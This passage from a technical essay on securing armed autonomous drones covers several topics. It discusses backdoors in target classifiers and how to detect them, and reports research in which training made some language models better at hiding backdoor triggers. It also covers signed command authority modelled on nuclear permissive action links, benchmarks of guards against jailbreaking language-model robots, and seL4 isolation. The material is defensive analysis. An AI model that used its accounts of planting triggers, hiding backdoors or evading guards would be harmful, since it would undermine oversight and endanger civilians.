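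| Test scenes | Chance that the trigger appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

Even then, the engineers may not notice the stripe's effect. If the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of ordinary scenes, a test of 300,000 scenes produces about 3,000 ordinary errors and three caused by the stripe. The engineers would have to notice that three of the roughly 3,000 mislabelled vehicles have the same stripe.

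Once the system is deployed, the adversary controls how often the trigger appears. If the trigger is a painted stripe, painting it on 20 farm trucks near a depot makes it common there overnight, however rare it was in the test scenes.

A large fleet might reveal the backdoor before an attack. If 200 drones each observe 1,000 vehicles a day, they will see the stripe by chance about twice a day. Operators in approval mode could notice the odd alarms and report them, but in supervised mode the first sign might be a strike. A much rarer trigger would give no such warning.

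### Records and signatures

The Pentagon's newest software rules, DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. They require software projects to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software" and to include this record in the evidence they submit about the software's security. DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

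This rule may not cover the photographs used to train a drone's classifier. It appears in a part of the instruction about using AI to develop software, and it most naturally applies to a model that writes code. It seems to cover the images used to test the classifier, but it covers the training images only if a trained classifier counts as software that they helped to generate. The rule's stated purpose of making "AI-driven components" traceable favours this broader reading, but a manufacturer could argue for the narrower one.

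Other parts of the instruction apply to software in general. Defence organisations must protect covered software from tampering while they build and distribute it, and produce a verifiable history of how it was built. Before they adopt an outside component, they must consider whether its source is trustworthy, whether its releases are digitally signed and whether a foreign adversary might control the project. The instruction exempts software still in research or early prototyping but applies once that software moves into acquisition or operational use, when a model that began as an experiment may lack the required history.

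Records of the datasets and models used in each system are most useful after someone discovers tampering. If a base model turns out to have a backdoor, an army with good records can ground the drones that use it and keep the rest flying. Records do not reveal the backdoor, since a complete and accurate list of datasets can include a poisoned one.

A digital signature on a dataset or model shows that nobody has changed the file since the holder of the key signed it. It would expose a model that an intruder had swapped on a download server, and a drone can check it at start-up, as it would for other signed software. It gives no protection against poisoning before the signing, or against an engineer who is entitled to sign. An army should therefore inspect its images, sign them immediately afterwards and train only on the signed copies.

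### Searching for triggers

TrojAI focused on finding backdoors in finished models, because a buyer often cannot see how a model was trained. Its testers, including the US standards institute NIST, built collections of clean and tampered models. Research teams then submitted detectors, which had to identify the tampered models in a collection the teams had not seen.

Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to find a change in the input that would cause it. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, though it takes far more computing.

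The testers scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. In a round with large language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored 1.0 on backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, the lowest score fell to about 0.5. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable backdoors typically lowered a detector's score by less than 0.05. A detector's score therefore depends heavily on which backdoors the testers plant, and an adversary can plant different ones.

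Detectors also raise false alarms on clean models. A model may learn a shortcut from its training images, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake this for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. If tampered models are rare, most of a detector's alarms may be wrong, as with the drone's own alarms when lawful targets are rare. For a weapon, though, a false alarm of this kind may still be useful because it can expose a dangerous shortcut. If the drone's classifier has learned that trucks on sand are armed, an adversary can exploit that as well as any backdoor, and the drone can mistake a civilian truck for an armed one even without an adversary.

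The reconstructed trigger may not help an engineer much. In the 2024 competition, 100 people tried to recognise triggers that detectors had reconstructed, choosing from eight options each time. With one team's reconstructions, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish but only 3 per cent recognised an apple, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

### Checks while the model is running

A designer who cannot rule out a backdoor can try to detect when it activates. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for robot-control models that learns from normal runs and looks for signs that a trigger has taken effect, including on tasks it has not seen before. In a test on a real robot, it caught every activation and raised no false alarms. Its true error rate could still be above zero, since even 100 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. On the patrol drone, the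 detector would also have to react before the missile is released, or within the few seconds afterwards when the operator can still steer it away.

The masking certificates designed against adversarial patches should also help here, because they do not depend on why the classifier reacts to the stripe. They fail if the trigger is larger than the masks allow for or changes the look of the whole image, as some of TrojAI's triggers did.

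### Retraining

Once a detector finds a backdoor, further training on clean data sometimes removes it, as with the older robot backdoors. But Zhou and colleagues' backdoor survived such training, and Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. They also cite experiments in which further training against bad behaviour made some language models better at recognising their triggers, so the behaviour became harder to find. An army should therefore not treat a repaired model as equivalent to one that nobody tampered with.

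Training a new model from scratch on trusted images avoids this doubt, but it needs many more images than fine-tuning does. An army with few images may get a less accurate recogniser, whose additional ordinary mistakes could kill more civilians than the backdoor would have. If the tampering affected only the fine-tuning, repeating that stage from the original base model takes fewer resources than training from scratch.

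### Models from independent sources

A drone can also carry two classifiers from different suppliers and fire only when both report an armed vehicle. If a stripe affects only one classifier, the drone does not fire. If each classifier has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000, and both backdoors would still have to respond to the same trigger.

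Requiring two classifiers to agree before a strike may work better against backdoors than against adversarial patterns, which often fool several classifiers at once. A planted trigger is unlikely to work on a model that the adversary never tampered with. However, the drone will miss more real targets, since either classifier can prevent a strike.

Two suppliers may have fine-tuned the same base model. If a backdoor in that model survives fine-tuning, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the chance that both classifiers contain it is close to 1 per cent again, and the same trigger would activate it in both. The army can rule out a shared source only if both suppliers disclose which base model and datasets they used.

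## Unauthorised commands

An adversary who can give a drone orders does not need to falsify its position, disguise a truck or poison its training images. In approval mode, the patrol drone fires when it receives the operator's reply, so a forged reply would be enough to make it fire. The drone therefore has to check that every command has authority, which means that it comes from the sender it names, is fresh and unaltered, and orders something that sender may order. For example, a recording of yesterday's approval fails only because it is not fresh, and a mechanic's genuine order to strike fails only because mechanics may not order strikes.

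### Signatures and sequence numbers

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Only the holder of the private key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an adversary changes one digit of the target's position in a signed order, the check fails. The drone stores only the public key, so an enemy who captures the drone does not get the private key needed to forge an order.

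Many small drones use a simpler scheme, in which both ends share one secret key. *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how this works in MAVLink, a common protocol for messages between drones and ground stations. The sender combines the key with the message and a timestamp, runs the result through a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and attaches the first 48 bits of the output. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the bits match. An adversary who sent 1,000 guesses a second would need about 8,900 years to try all of the about 281 trillion (2⁴⁸) possible values.

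Neither kind of signature prevents replay. If the operator approves a strike on an armed pickup at six o'clock, an adversary can record the approval and resend it, with its genuine signature, at seven, when a farm truck is standing in the same place. The usual defence is a sequence number that rises with every message, so the drone can reject numbers it has already passed. MAVLink uses its timestamp for this, and also rejects messages more than a minute behind the receiver's clock. The drone has to keep the last number even if it loses power, so MAVLink recommends saving it at least once a minute.

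For a strike, the operator's approval should also be tied to the specific request. If the operator's signature covers the request number, the image, the map position and an expiry time 20 seconds ahead, an approval for one truck cannot be reused to strike another. The operator may still approve the wrong target if the image or map is wrong.

PX4, a free autopilot program, supports MAVLink's message signatures but leaves them off by default, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rated the missing authentication 9.3 out of 10 for severity in its March 2026 notice *CVE-2026-1579*, because anyone who could reach an unsigned message link could command the drone. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, relayed PX4's advice to turn signing on and knew of no public case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

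### Separate authority to arm

A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key. It does not show what the sender may order. PX4 uses a single key for the ground station, the autopilot and any attached computer or camera, so a breach of the camera could give an adversary the means to sign whatever the ground station can. Designers can avoid this by giving different people different keys and having the drone check which orders each key covers. The patrol drone might use these rules:

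| Order | Signatures required | What someone with all the required keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the patrol route | The operator's | Leave the depot unwatched |
| Arm for one strike | The operator's and the duty officer's | Order strikes inside the marked zone |
| Change the target list or the marked zone | Two headquarters officers' | Redefine who may be attacked and where |

The drone itself must enforce these rules. If only the ground station enforces them, an adversary who breaks into the ground station can ignore them.

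Signatures and sequence numbers do not protect against a stolen key, because the thief can sign new messages with new numbers. The owner can cancel the key after discovering the theft, but this works only if the drone receives the cancellation. Keys that expire daily limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft, but an armed drone could still do serious harm within a day.

The more drones share a key, the more likely the enemy is to capture it. If the 200 drones of the earlier fleet all carry the same key, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being captured in a month, the enemy has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of obtaining at least one copy that month. That copy would work on every other drone. If each drone has a different key, the enemy gains only the key to a drone it already has.

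An insider, such as a duty officer who wants to attack the market, can use their own credentials to sign an order that passes every check. Requiring a second signature helps only if the second officer reads the order before signing it.

### Permissive action links and the always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons posed this problem decades earlier. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, mentions the "always/never rule" that a weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The two demands conflict because a check that can stop a false order can also stop a genuine one.

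A calculation with invented numbers shows how sharply they conflict. Suppose each officer has a 95 per cent chance of being reachable in time and a 0.1 per cent chance of turning disloyal in a given year, and that these events are all independent.

| Officers who must sign | Chance that a genuine order goes out | Chance in a year that insiders could send a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
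| Both of two | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3 in 1,000 |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 3 in 1,000,000 |

Requiring two officers to both authorise an order makes misuse much rarer but doubles the share of genuine orders that fail. Accepting authorisation from any two of three officers makes both misuse and failed orders rarer than with a single officer, but requires a third officer. If the three serve together and share a grievance, their loyalties are no longer independent and the figures in the last column are too optimistic.

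A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without a code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reconstructs the history of these locks from public records. In the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries and worried that a host government might use them. American commanders opposed the locks, partly from resentment and partly because they feared that locked weapons would be less reliable. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962. The generals came to accept them because locked weapons could be kept closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

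Bellovin concludes that such a lock must interrupt a path that every detonation depends on, and that the vital secret must stay outside the weapon so that nobody can learn the code by taking the weapon apart. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts. If it allowed ten attempts, someone guessing a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

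The lock is one of several barriers. Modern weapons also need a signal of human intent that a person must enter and the weapon cannot store, and many need a second signal from sensors that detect the expected flight path. Missile crews cannot launch without a code from outside. Whenever anyone has access to a weapon, at least two vetted people must be present, each able to recognise if the other does something wrong.

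The Department of Defense requires the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, under normal conditions and before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. This limit does not cover deliberate misuse, for which the department has a more modest aim. Its 1996 manual, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control*, describes measures that "prevent or delay" such misuse. Bellovin notes that the pattern of the human-intent signal is not secret, because it is meant to be a pattern that lightning or a fire could never produce by chance. Codes and guards therefore have to protect the weapon against people who know the pattern.

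The "always" half of the rule is easier to measure. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes how US Strategic Command tests how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out. Commanders who have a figure for only one half of the rule will tend to improve that half.

The launch code for missiles based in the United States was reportedly a row of zeros for years. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) attributes this partly to politics, since senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took his order as an insult. Real codes came into use after Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, complained to Congress. The US Air Force has said that nobody ever used such a code to enable a missile, which is not quite a denial that the code was set. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) notes that the locks belonged to the launch system and were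 not permissive action links. In either case, the lesson for drone designers is that soldiers will find a way to leave a lock open if they believe it may stop them from defending themselves.

### Cheap drones in large numbers

The patrol drone can use the same basic arrangement as nuclear weapons. A small separate circuit could block the electrical path to the missile's release until it receives a signed permission, and the circuit would need only a public key to check the signature. Tamper-resistant chips are cheap enough to put in bank cards. The rest of the nuclear precedent depends on conditions that cheap drones do not meet.

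The design of a small military drone must assume that the enemy will capture it and examine it at leisure, because an army expects to lose many drones over enemy territory, where nobody can guard them. By contrast, guards surround a nuclear weapon for its whole life, and its capture would be an emergency. When the United States offered the Soviet Union its nuclear weapon locks in 1971, Soviet officials declined, according to Bellovin, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people".

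Nuclear orders are also extremely rare. If each of 200 drones asks for permission ten times a day and two officers must sign each request, that requires 4,000 signatures a day. At 30 seconds each, they take about 33 hours of officers' time. Officers under that load will sign without looking, or ask for a code as easy to enter as a row of zeros.

Poor communications make the conflict worse. Bellovin notes that some messages to submerged submarines travel at one bit a minute. At that rate, a common type of 512-bit digital signature would take eight and a half hours to arrive, and a 48-bit MAVLink signature would take 48 minutes. Submarine missiles received a use-control system only by 1997, decades after Kennedy's order. Drones face jamming during the part of the flight when they most need permission, which tempts armies to grant it before take-off.

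Permission granted in advance leaves much more undecided for an autonomous weapon than for a missile. A permissive action link controls whether a weapon can be armed, and the target is normally settled by then. A drone in supervised mode picks its targets after it is armed, so even with a valid code it can carry out a strike that no officer considered. An article in War on the Rocks makes the related point that safeguards on nuclear forces concentrate on the time before the President authorises use, while the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. The patrol drone's permission should therefore specify an area, a time limit and a number of missiles. An adversary who corrupts the drone's position or its classifier can still misuse the permission, but only within those limits.

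Losing control of one cheap drone is far less serious than losing control of a nuclear weapon, so an army can tolerate weaker protection against unauthorised commands on each drone if no single key works on all of them.

### When orders and observations are both text

So far, commands have been easy to recognise because they arrive in a fixed format and the drone's software treats everything else as data. A language model that directs a robot instead receives a written instruction with a description of the surroundings, and produces a list of actions. The instruction and description reach the model as one stream of text or, in models that take images, as a mixture of text and images that may also contain writing. The model has learned to respond to what words mean, and no fixed boundary separates the words it should obey from those it should treat only as information.

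Signing a channel does not separate authorised commands from the other text it carries. A signature can show that an image came from the robot's own camera, but it does not turn a notice on a wall in that image into a command, whoever wrote it. A signed instruction may also contain text that an authorised user pasted from somebody else. Researchers have induced language-model robots, including commercial ones, to accept harmful tasks.

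Restricting who can write to the model and labelling each piece of text with its source both help, but the model may still act on a labelled observation as if it were an order. Designers have therefore concentrated on guards that check the resulting plan, whatever text led to it.

### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a guard called RoboGuard with two stages. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules in ordinary language. The tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot operates, a second language model reads these rules and the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and people. This model never sees the user's instruction. It turns the rules into precise restrictions for the present surroundings, and the software combines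 them into one condition:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

where each φ is the restriction derived from one rule and ∧ means "and".

Suppose the map shows a hall, a storeroom and a yard with a person in it, and the robot plans to run into that person. The second model might write "at every step, do not go to the yard". The second stage, which contains no language model, translates the plan into the same logical notation and checks it one step at a time. A plan that goes to the hall and then the yard breaks the restriction at its second step, so the guard rejects it and makes the robot follow the restrictions instead. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result satisfies φ_safe whatever plan the first model proposes, but they do not prove that φ_safe contains every restriction it should.

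The guard was tested on a planner based on GPT-4o, using seven harmful behaviours such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Each behaviour was worded in ten ways and tried in three kinds of simulated surroundings, which gave 210 trials for each type of attack.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed form of manipulation | 82.3% | 0.9% |
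| Automated manipulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, with full knowledge of the guard | – | 5.2% |

The robot completed all its safe tasks with and without the guard. On a real wheeled robot, the automated attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero with the guard, over 35 trials. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 8 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because the trials used different wordings of only seven harmful requests and so were not independent.

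Most of the remaining failures began with the second model, which sometimes missed a restriction, for instance by not recognising that a hammer can be a weapon. When it did not reason step by step, the attack's success rate in one environment rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. When its answers were also made more random, the rate rose to 25.7 per cent. The logical check worked equally well throughout, but the restrictions it used were worse.

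RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one real-world test, the map at first contained no people, so the guard imposed no restriction until the robot found a person. If spoofing shifts the map or a printed pattern hides someone from the camera, the guard does not protect the area where people actually are. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would defeat RoboGuard.

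### Independent tests of the guards

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much less favourable result. It compared six guards in a household simulator, using 300 unsafe instructions, five types of attack and 300 safe tasks. Without a guard, 47.7 per cent of the manipulated instructions led to harm in the simulation. With RoboGuard, 23.9 per cent did, and in 82 per cent of cases the guard never intervened.

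Differences in the hazards probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. The simulator's dangers include fires, electric shocks and poisoning, while RoboGuard's original rules and tests were mostly about where a robot goes and whom it might hurt there. Wang and colleagues credit the reduction in harm to the guard sending rejected plans back for revision. But harm fell by 24 percentage points and the guard intervened in only 18 per cent of cases, so something else in the set-up must have prevented some of the harm.

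Of the other guards, Llama Guard and EMBGuard are models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, and AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action. *RoboSafe* (2025) also checks actions against executable rules, but its rules come from a model that processes images and language. The results below are for versions that read text only.

| Guard | Intervened on manipulated instructions | Intervened on safe tasks | Harm still occurred |
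|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, checking actions | 19.5% | 3.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard, checking the instruction | 60.0% | 2.7% | 20.1% |
| Llama Guard, checking the plan | 55.6% | 21.7% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan | 62.0% | 31.1% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe, checking actions | 92.8% | 91.0% | 5.8% |

RoboSafe hardly distinguished between safe and harmful tasks in this test, although it looks the safest of the guards. It intervened almost as often on safe tasks as on harmful ones, and the robot completed only 11 per cent of its safe tasks, compared with 65 per cent without a guard. A drone with such a guard would rarely harm anyone by mistake, but it would also rarely defend the depot, and its crew would soon want the guard removed. Llama Guard distinguished far better between safe and harmful tasks when it checked the instruction, but it still let 40 per cent of the manipulated instructions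 through.

Guards that check one action at a time can also miss steps that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, a robot may turn on a hob or leave the kitchen, but it should not turn on the hob and then leave. In the benchmark *CAPSafe* (2026), several models recognised more than 91 per cent of unsafe single actions, yet many of the plans that completed their tasks still broke safety rules. For the three strongest models, about two thirds of the unsafe tasks involved a hazard while the plan was under way, even when the models had reviewed their own work.

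*PlanGuard* (2026) describes small models that judge a whole plan at once. The larger model reached an F1 score of 87 per cent, 18 points higher than EMBGuard when judging one step at a time. F1 combines the share of unsafe plans that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both are 87 per cent, the guard still misses about one unsafe plan in eight.

### Whether a language-model guard shares the weakness

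A guard that reads the same manipulated text as the planner can be fooled by it too. When EMBGuard checked the instruction, it missed 8 per cent of cases under one type of attack and 65 per cent under another, so its average rate is a poor guide to its performance against an adversary who can choose the attack. Wang and colleagues found that adding the robot's camera image did not help the guards, and the harm that got past Llama Guard's check of the plan rose from 21 to 34 per cent. They suggest that ordinary household scenes make an instruction seem more innocent, and warn that images also give an adversary another means of attack.

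RoboGuard avoids the most direct form of the problem by keeping the user's words away from its second model. The 5.2 per cent success rate of attackers who knew everything about the guard suggests that this works fairly well, at least for the hazards in that test. But an adversary's words can still reach the guard through the map if the mapping software copies writing from the surroundings into its labels. Designers can close this route by restricting labels to a fixed list, so that the map records "sign" but not what is written on it.

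The planner and the guard may also fail together for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o for both, so if it does not associate an object with danger, neither the plan nor the restrictions will account for that danger. Using a different model for the guard would reduce this shared risk, though models trained on similar text may share many blind spots. Persuasion cannot change AgentSpec's fixed rules, but they prevented only about a quarter of the harm because they stop only what somebody thought to prohibit.

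All these tests used unarmed robots, most of them simulated, and no guard came close to a failure rate that would be acceptable for missiles. Checking also takes time. RoboGuard's own processing averaged 7.6 seconds per task in the household tests, and in that time a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 105 metres.

An armed drone is safer if its language model has no authority to arm its weapons. The model may propose a strike, but only the officers hold the signing keys, and the circuit that releases the missile accepts only orders they have signed. Manipulated text can then make the model send a false request, but it can't produce a valid order. The officers should see the original camera image and the drone's position along with the model's description, since a manipulated model could describe a bus full of shoppers as a truck full of fighters.

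## Keeping a breach away from the weapon

The circuit that releases the patrol drone's missile can block unsigned orders only if no program on the drone can alter or bypass it. The drone runs many programs, and its designers cannot expect to find every flaw in them. Attackers are also getting faster. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. Designers should therefore assume that an adversary will breach some component, and build the drone so that the breach does not reach the missile.

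Isolation is a design in which a breach of one component cannot spread to others except through checked channels. It relies on least privilege, the principle that each component gets only the access its job requires. For example, the camera software has to read the cameras and send labels to the planning program, but it doesn't need to write to the navigation program's memory. The trusted core (or trusted computing base) is the part of the system that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Isolation can contain flaws outside this core.

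Suppose the drone runs ten programs, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a breach in a year. If every program can operate the missile release, the chance that an intruder reaches it that year is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If only one program can, the chance is 5 per cent. If one in a hundred intruders in the other nine programs could break out and reach the release, the chance would rise only to about 5.4 per cent.

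### What testers found in American weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017 for its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could let an adversary defeat the weapon's mission. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day.

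Once inside, testers could often move through the system and gain more rights. One weapon restricted ordinary users' rights but did not encrypt its internal messages, so any user could read an administrator's password. In another, the testers took over the operators' terminals and watched what the operators saw.

The operators often failed to notice the intrusions. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. Another weapon's alarm system detected the intruders, but the operators ignored it because it always showed red. When testers forced a restart to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Isolation helps here because it works even if nobody knows about the breach.

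Programmes did not always fix the flaws they knew about. One had fixed only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. Another was supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months.

Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an adversary would. The testers replied that an adversary could spend months or years on an attack, while one of their teams had only 41 hours. This is a good reply for a major weapon, because a hostile state would study it at length. But the tested weapons were still in development, and their makers may have fixed some flaws before delivery.

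Later GAO findings mostly concern how programmes manage the risk. GAO (2021) found that some weapon contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had carried out cybersecurity assessments before key decisions. Of 19 programmes on a faster development track, only four had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to their next stage. The B-52 bomber's new radar will go through two important cybersecurity tests only after production starts.

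Most programmes also had no strategy for zero trust, the principle that a system should verify every request for access, even from inside its own network. Some explained that their weapon had no network connection, but GAO had warned in 2018 that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers. These figures show how carefully programmes look for flaws and plan for intruders, not how many flaws remain. In December, *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported that defence leaders were working to secure older hardware.

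There is little public evidence of real cyberattacks on weapons. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* cites a US Defense Science Board report on possible failed attempts to plant malicious parts or code in critical weapons. It also cites a French military academy's argument that weapons are hard to attack because they have few entry points and use unusual technology. That argument is weaker for cheap drones built from commercial parts.

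In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robot dogs and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. A nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot, which could then take over others within range. The flaw was in a function for connecting the robot to a network, and that function does not need to control the robot's legs.

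### The seL4 microkernel

A kernel is the central program of an operating system and controls which other programs may use the computer's memory and devices. An ordinary kernel is very large, and one flaw in it can expose everything on the machine. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full privileges and leaves the rest to separate programs. The microkernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code.

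A program running on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores all the tokens, so a program cannot forge one. The patrol drone's camera software might hold a token for sending messages to the planning program but none for the navigation program's memory.

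Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe mathematical proofs about seL4 that a computer has checked. The central proof shows that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows.

The proof covers all of these behaviours, including those that a test would miss. Further proofs show that no component can gain more rights than the system's access policy gives it, or change data or learn another component's data without permission. If the policy does not let the camera software write to the navigation program's memory, the camera software cannot alter the computed position stored there.

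The proofs do not show that the policy is sensible. If an engineer mistakenly lets the camera software write to the firing circuit, seL4 will allow it. Such mistakes are easy to make because even a small drone's software involves tens of thousands of objects and tokens. Klein and colleagues therefore use a tool that generates the settings from a diagram of the components, together with a proof that the settings match the diagram.

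The proofs also leave out timing. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long another program takes to do something. This matters most for a drone that shares a secret key with its ground station, as in MAVLink's scheme.

### The quadcopter and the helicopter

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It hired a red team, professional testers who play the attacker. In 2013 the red team broke into the original software of the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to Klein and colleagues, the team could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere.

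The researchers first developed their defences on a modified commercial quadcopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes its two computers. The flight computer read the sensors and controlled the motors. The mission computer communicated with the ground station, ran the camera software and used seL4 to keep its programs apart.

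The camera software and a deliberately insecure wireless link ran inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a complete computer. A small encryption component stood between the virtual machine and the flight computer. It alone held the keys, and it forwarded a command only after checking that the command came from the ground station. The design had to meet four requirements:

- The flight computer receives only authenticated commands from the ground station.
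- It receives no other messages.
- The keys do not leak.
- The camera software cannot influence the flight.

The designers assumed that the camera, its software and all outside communications might be hostile. They also assumed that nobody could break the encryption, and they excluded jamming.

The red team had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and finished programs. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records that by August 2015 the quadcopter carried a virtual machine provided for the red team to attack, so the team did not have to break in. In the project's demonstration, an attack succeeded against an unsecured quadcopter and failed against the secured one.

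Boeing's engineers did most of the work to fit the same protection to the helicopter. The flight computer kept its commercial operating system, which lacked comparable proofs. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer isolated the flight computer from the outside world. According to Trustworthy Systems, the helicopter first flew with seL4 on its mission computer in July 2015.

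Fisher, the programme's first manager, explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the red team placed its code in the part of the mission computer that ran the camera software. An article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website reports that the team had six weeks with the helicopter and more access to its network than real attackers could expect. The team failed to break out of the camera software's part of the computer or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

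In February 2017 the helicopter flew a course around hills in Arizona while malicious camera software and a virus introduced during maintenance attacked it. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA mentions two test pilots on board, while Klein and colleagues mention only the safety pilot.

The contrast with 2013 is strong evidence that isolation works on a real aircraft. The red team's failure alone would be weaker evidence, since another team with more time might have succeeded, but the proofs rule out many kinds of attack that no team tried. The proofs do not cover the whole aircraft, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their tools do not yet prove a whole system secure.

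The experiments also tested only control of the flight, not the choice of targets. An intruder confined to the helicopter's camera software could not steer the aircraft, but could presumably still have falsified the pictures. If a drone uses its camera to recognise targets, false pictures may be enough to turn it on civilians.

### What a breach of each component can reach

The patrol drone's designers could give each of its main programs a separate compartment and put the firing circuit and its check for a signed permission on their own chip.

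| Breached component | What the intruder can do | What the intruder cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Label a farm truck "armed vehicle" and show the operator a false picture | Change the position or sign a permission |
| Navigation | Place the market inside the marked zone | Change the picture or sign a permission |
| Planning program | Request a strike on anything at any time | Sign a permission |
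| Radio software | Block or delay messages, including an order to abort | Forge a signed message |
| Firing circuit | Release every missile | – |

In approval mode, an intruder in any of the first four components still has to get a person to sign. Of the four, the camera software helps the intruder most, because the operator relies on its picture. If the heat camera has its own compartment and signed channel to the operator, the intruder has to breach that compartment too.

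In supervised mode the drone already holds a permission to fire, and an intruder in the radio software can block the operator's objection. The permission's limits on area, time and number of missiles still apply. The firing circuit can enforce the time and missile limits without relying on the other programs. To enforce the area limit, it needs the drone's position, so a breach of the navigation program defeats that limit unless the circuit has another source of position.

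A compromised planning program could also use a valid permission to strike the wrong target. If the operator approves a strike on an armed pickup, the program could present that permission to the circuit while pointing the missile at a bus. The circuit would release the missile because the signature is genuine. To prevent this, the circuit should pass the approved target directly to the missile's guidance, and the planning program should have no other channel to the guidance. The operator's corrections during flight also need signatures.

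An intruder who breaches the firing circuit can fire the weapon, so the circuit's software should be as small as possible. If programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines, two million lines of camera, navigation and planning software would contain about 200 flaws. A 2,000-line program for checking permissions would contain 0.2 on average, and it is short enough that engineers might be able to prove it correct.

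### Signed start-up and remote attestation

Isolation gives no protection if someone can replace the software that enforces it. Secure boot makes this harder. When the drone powers on, a short program built permanently into the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. If a technician has installed an altered kernel, the check fails and the drone does not start.

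The signature check at start-up also accepts old versions of the software, which are genuinely signed but may contain known flaws, so the chip needs to store a minimum version number that can only go up. The check does not stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in genuine software once it is running. Restarting the drone before each patrol removes intruder code held only in working memory, though the intruder may get back in through the same flaw.

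Remote attestation lets the depot check which software a drone started with. As each program loads, a protected chip updates a running fingerprint:

new fingerprint = H(old fingerprint, program),

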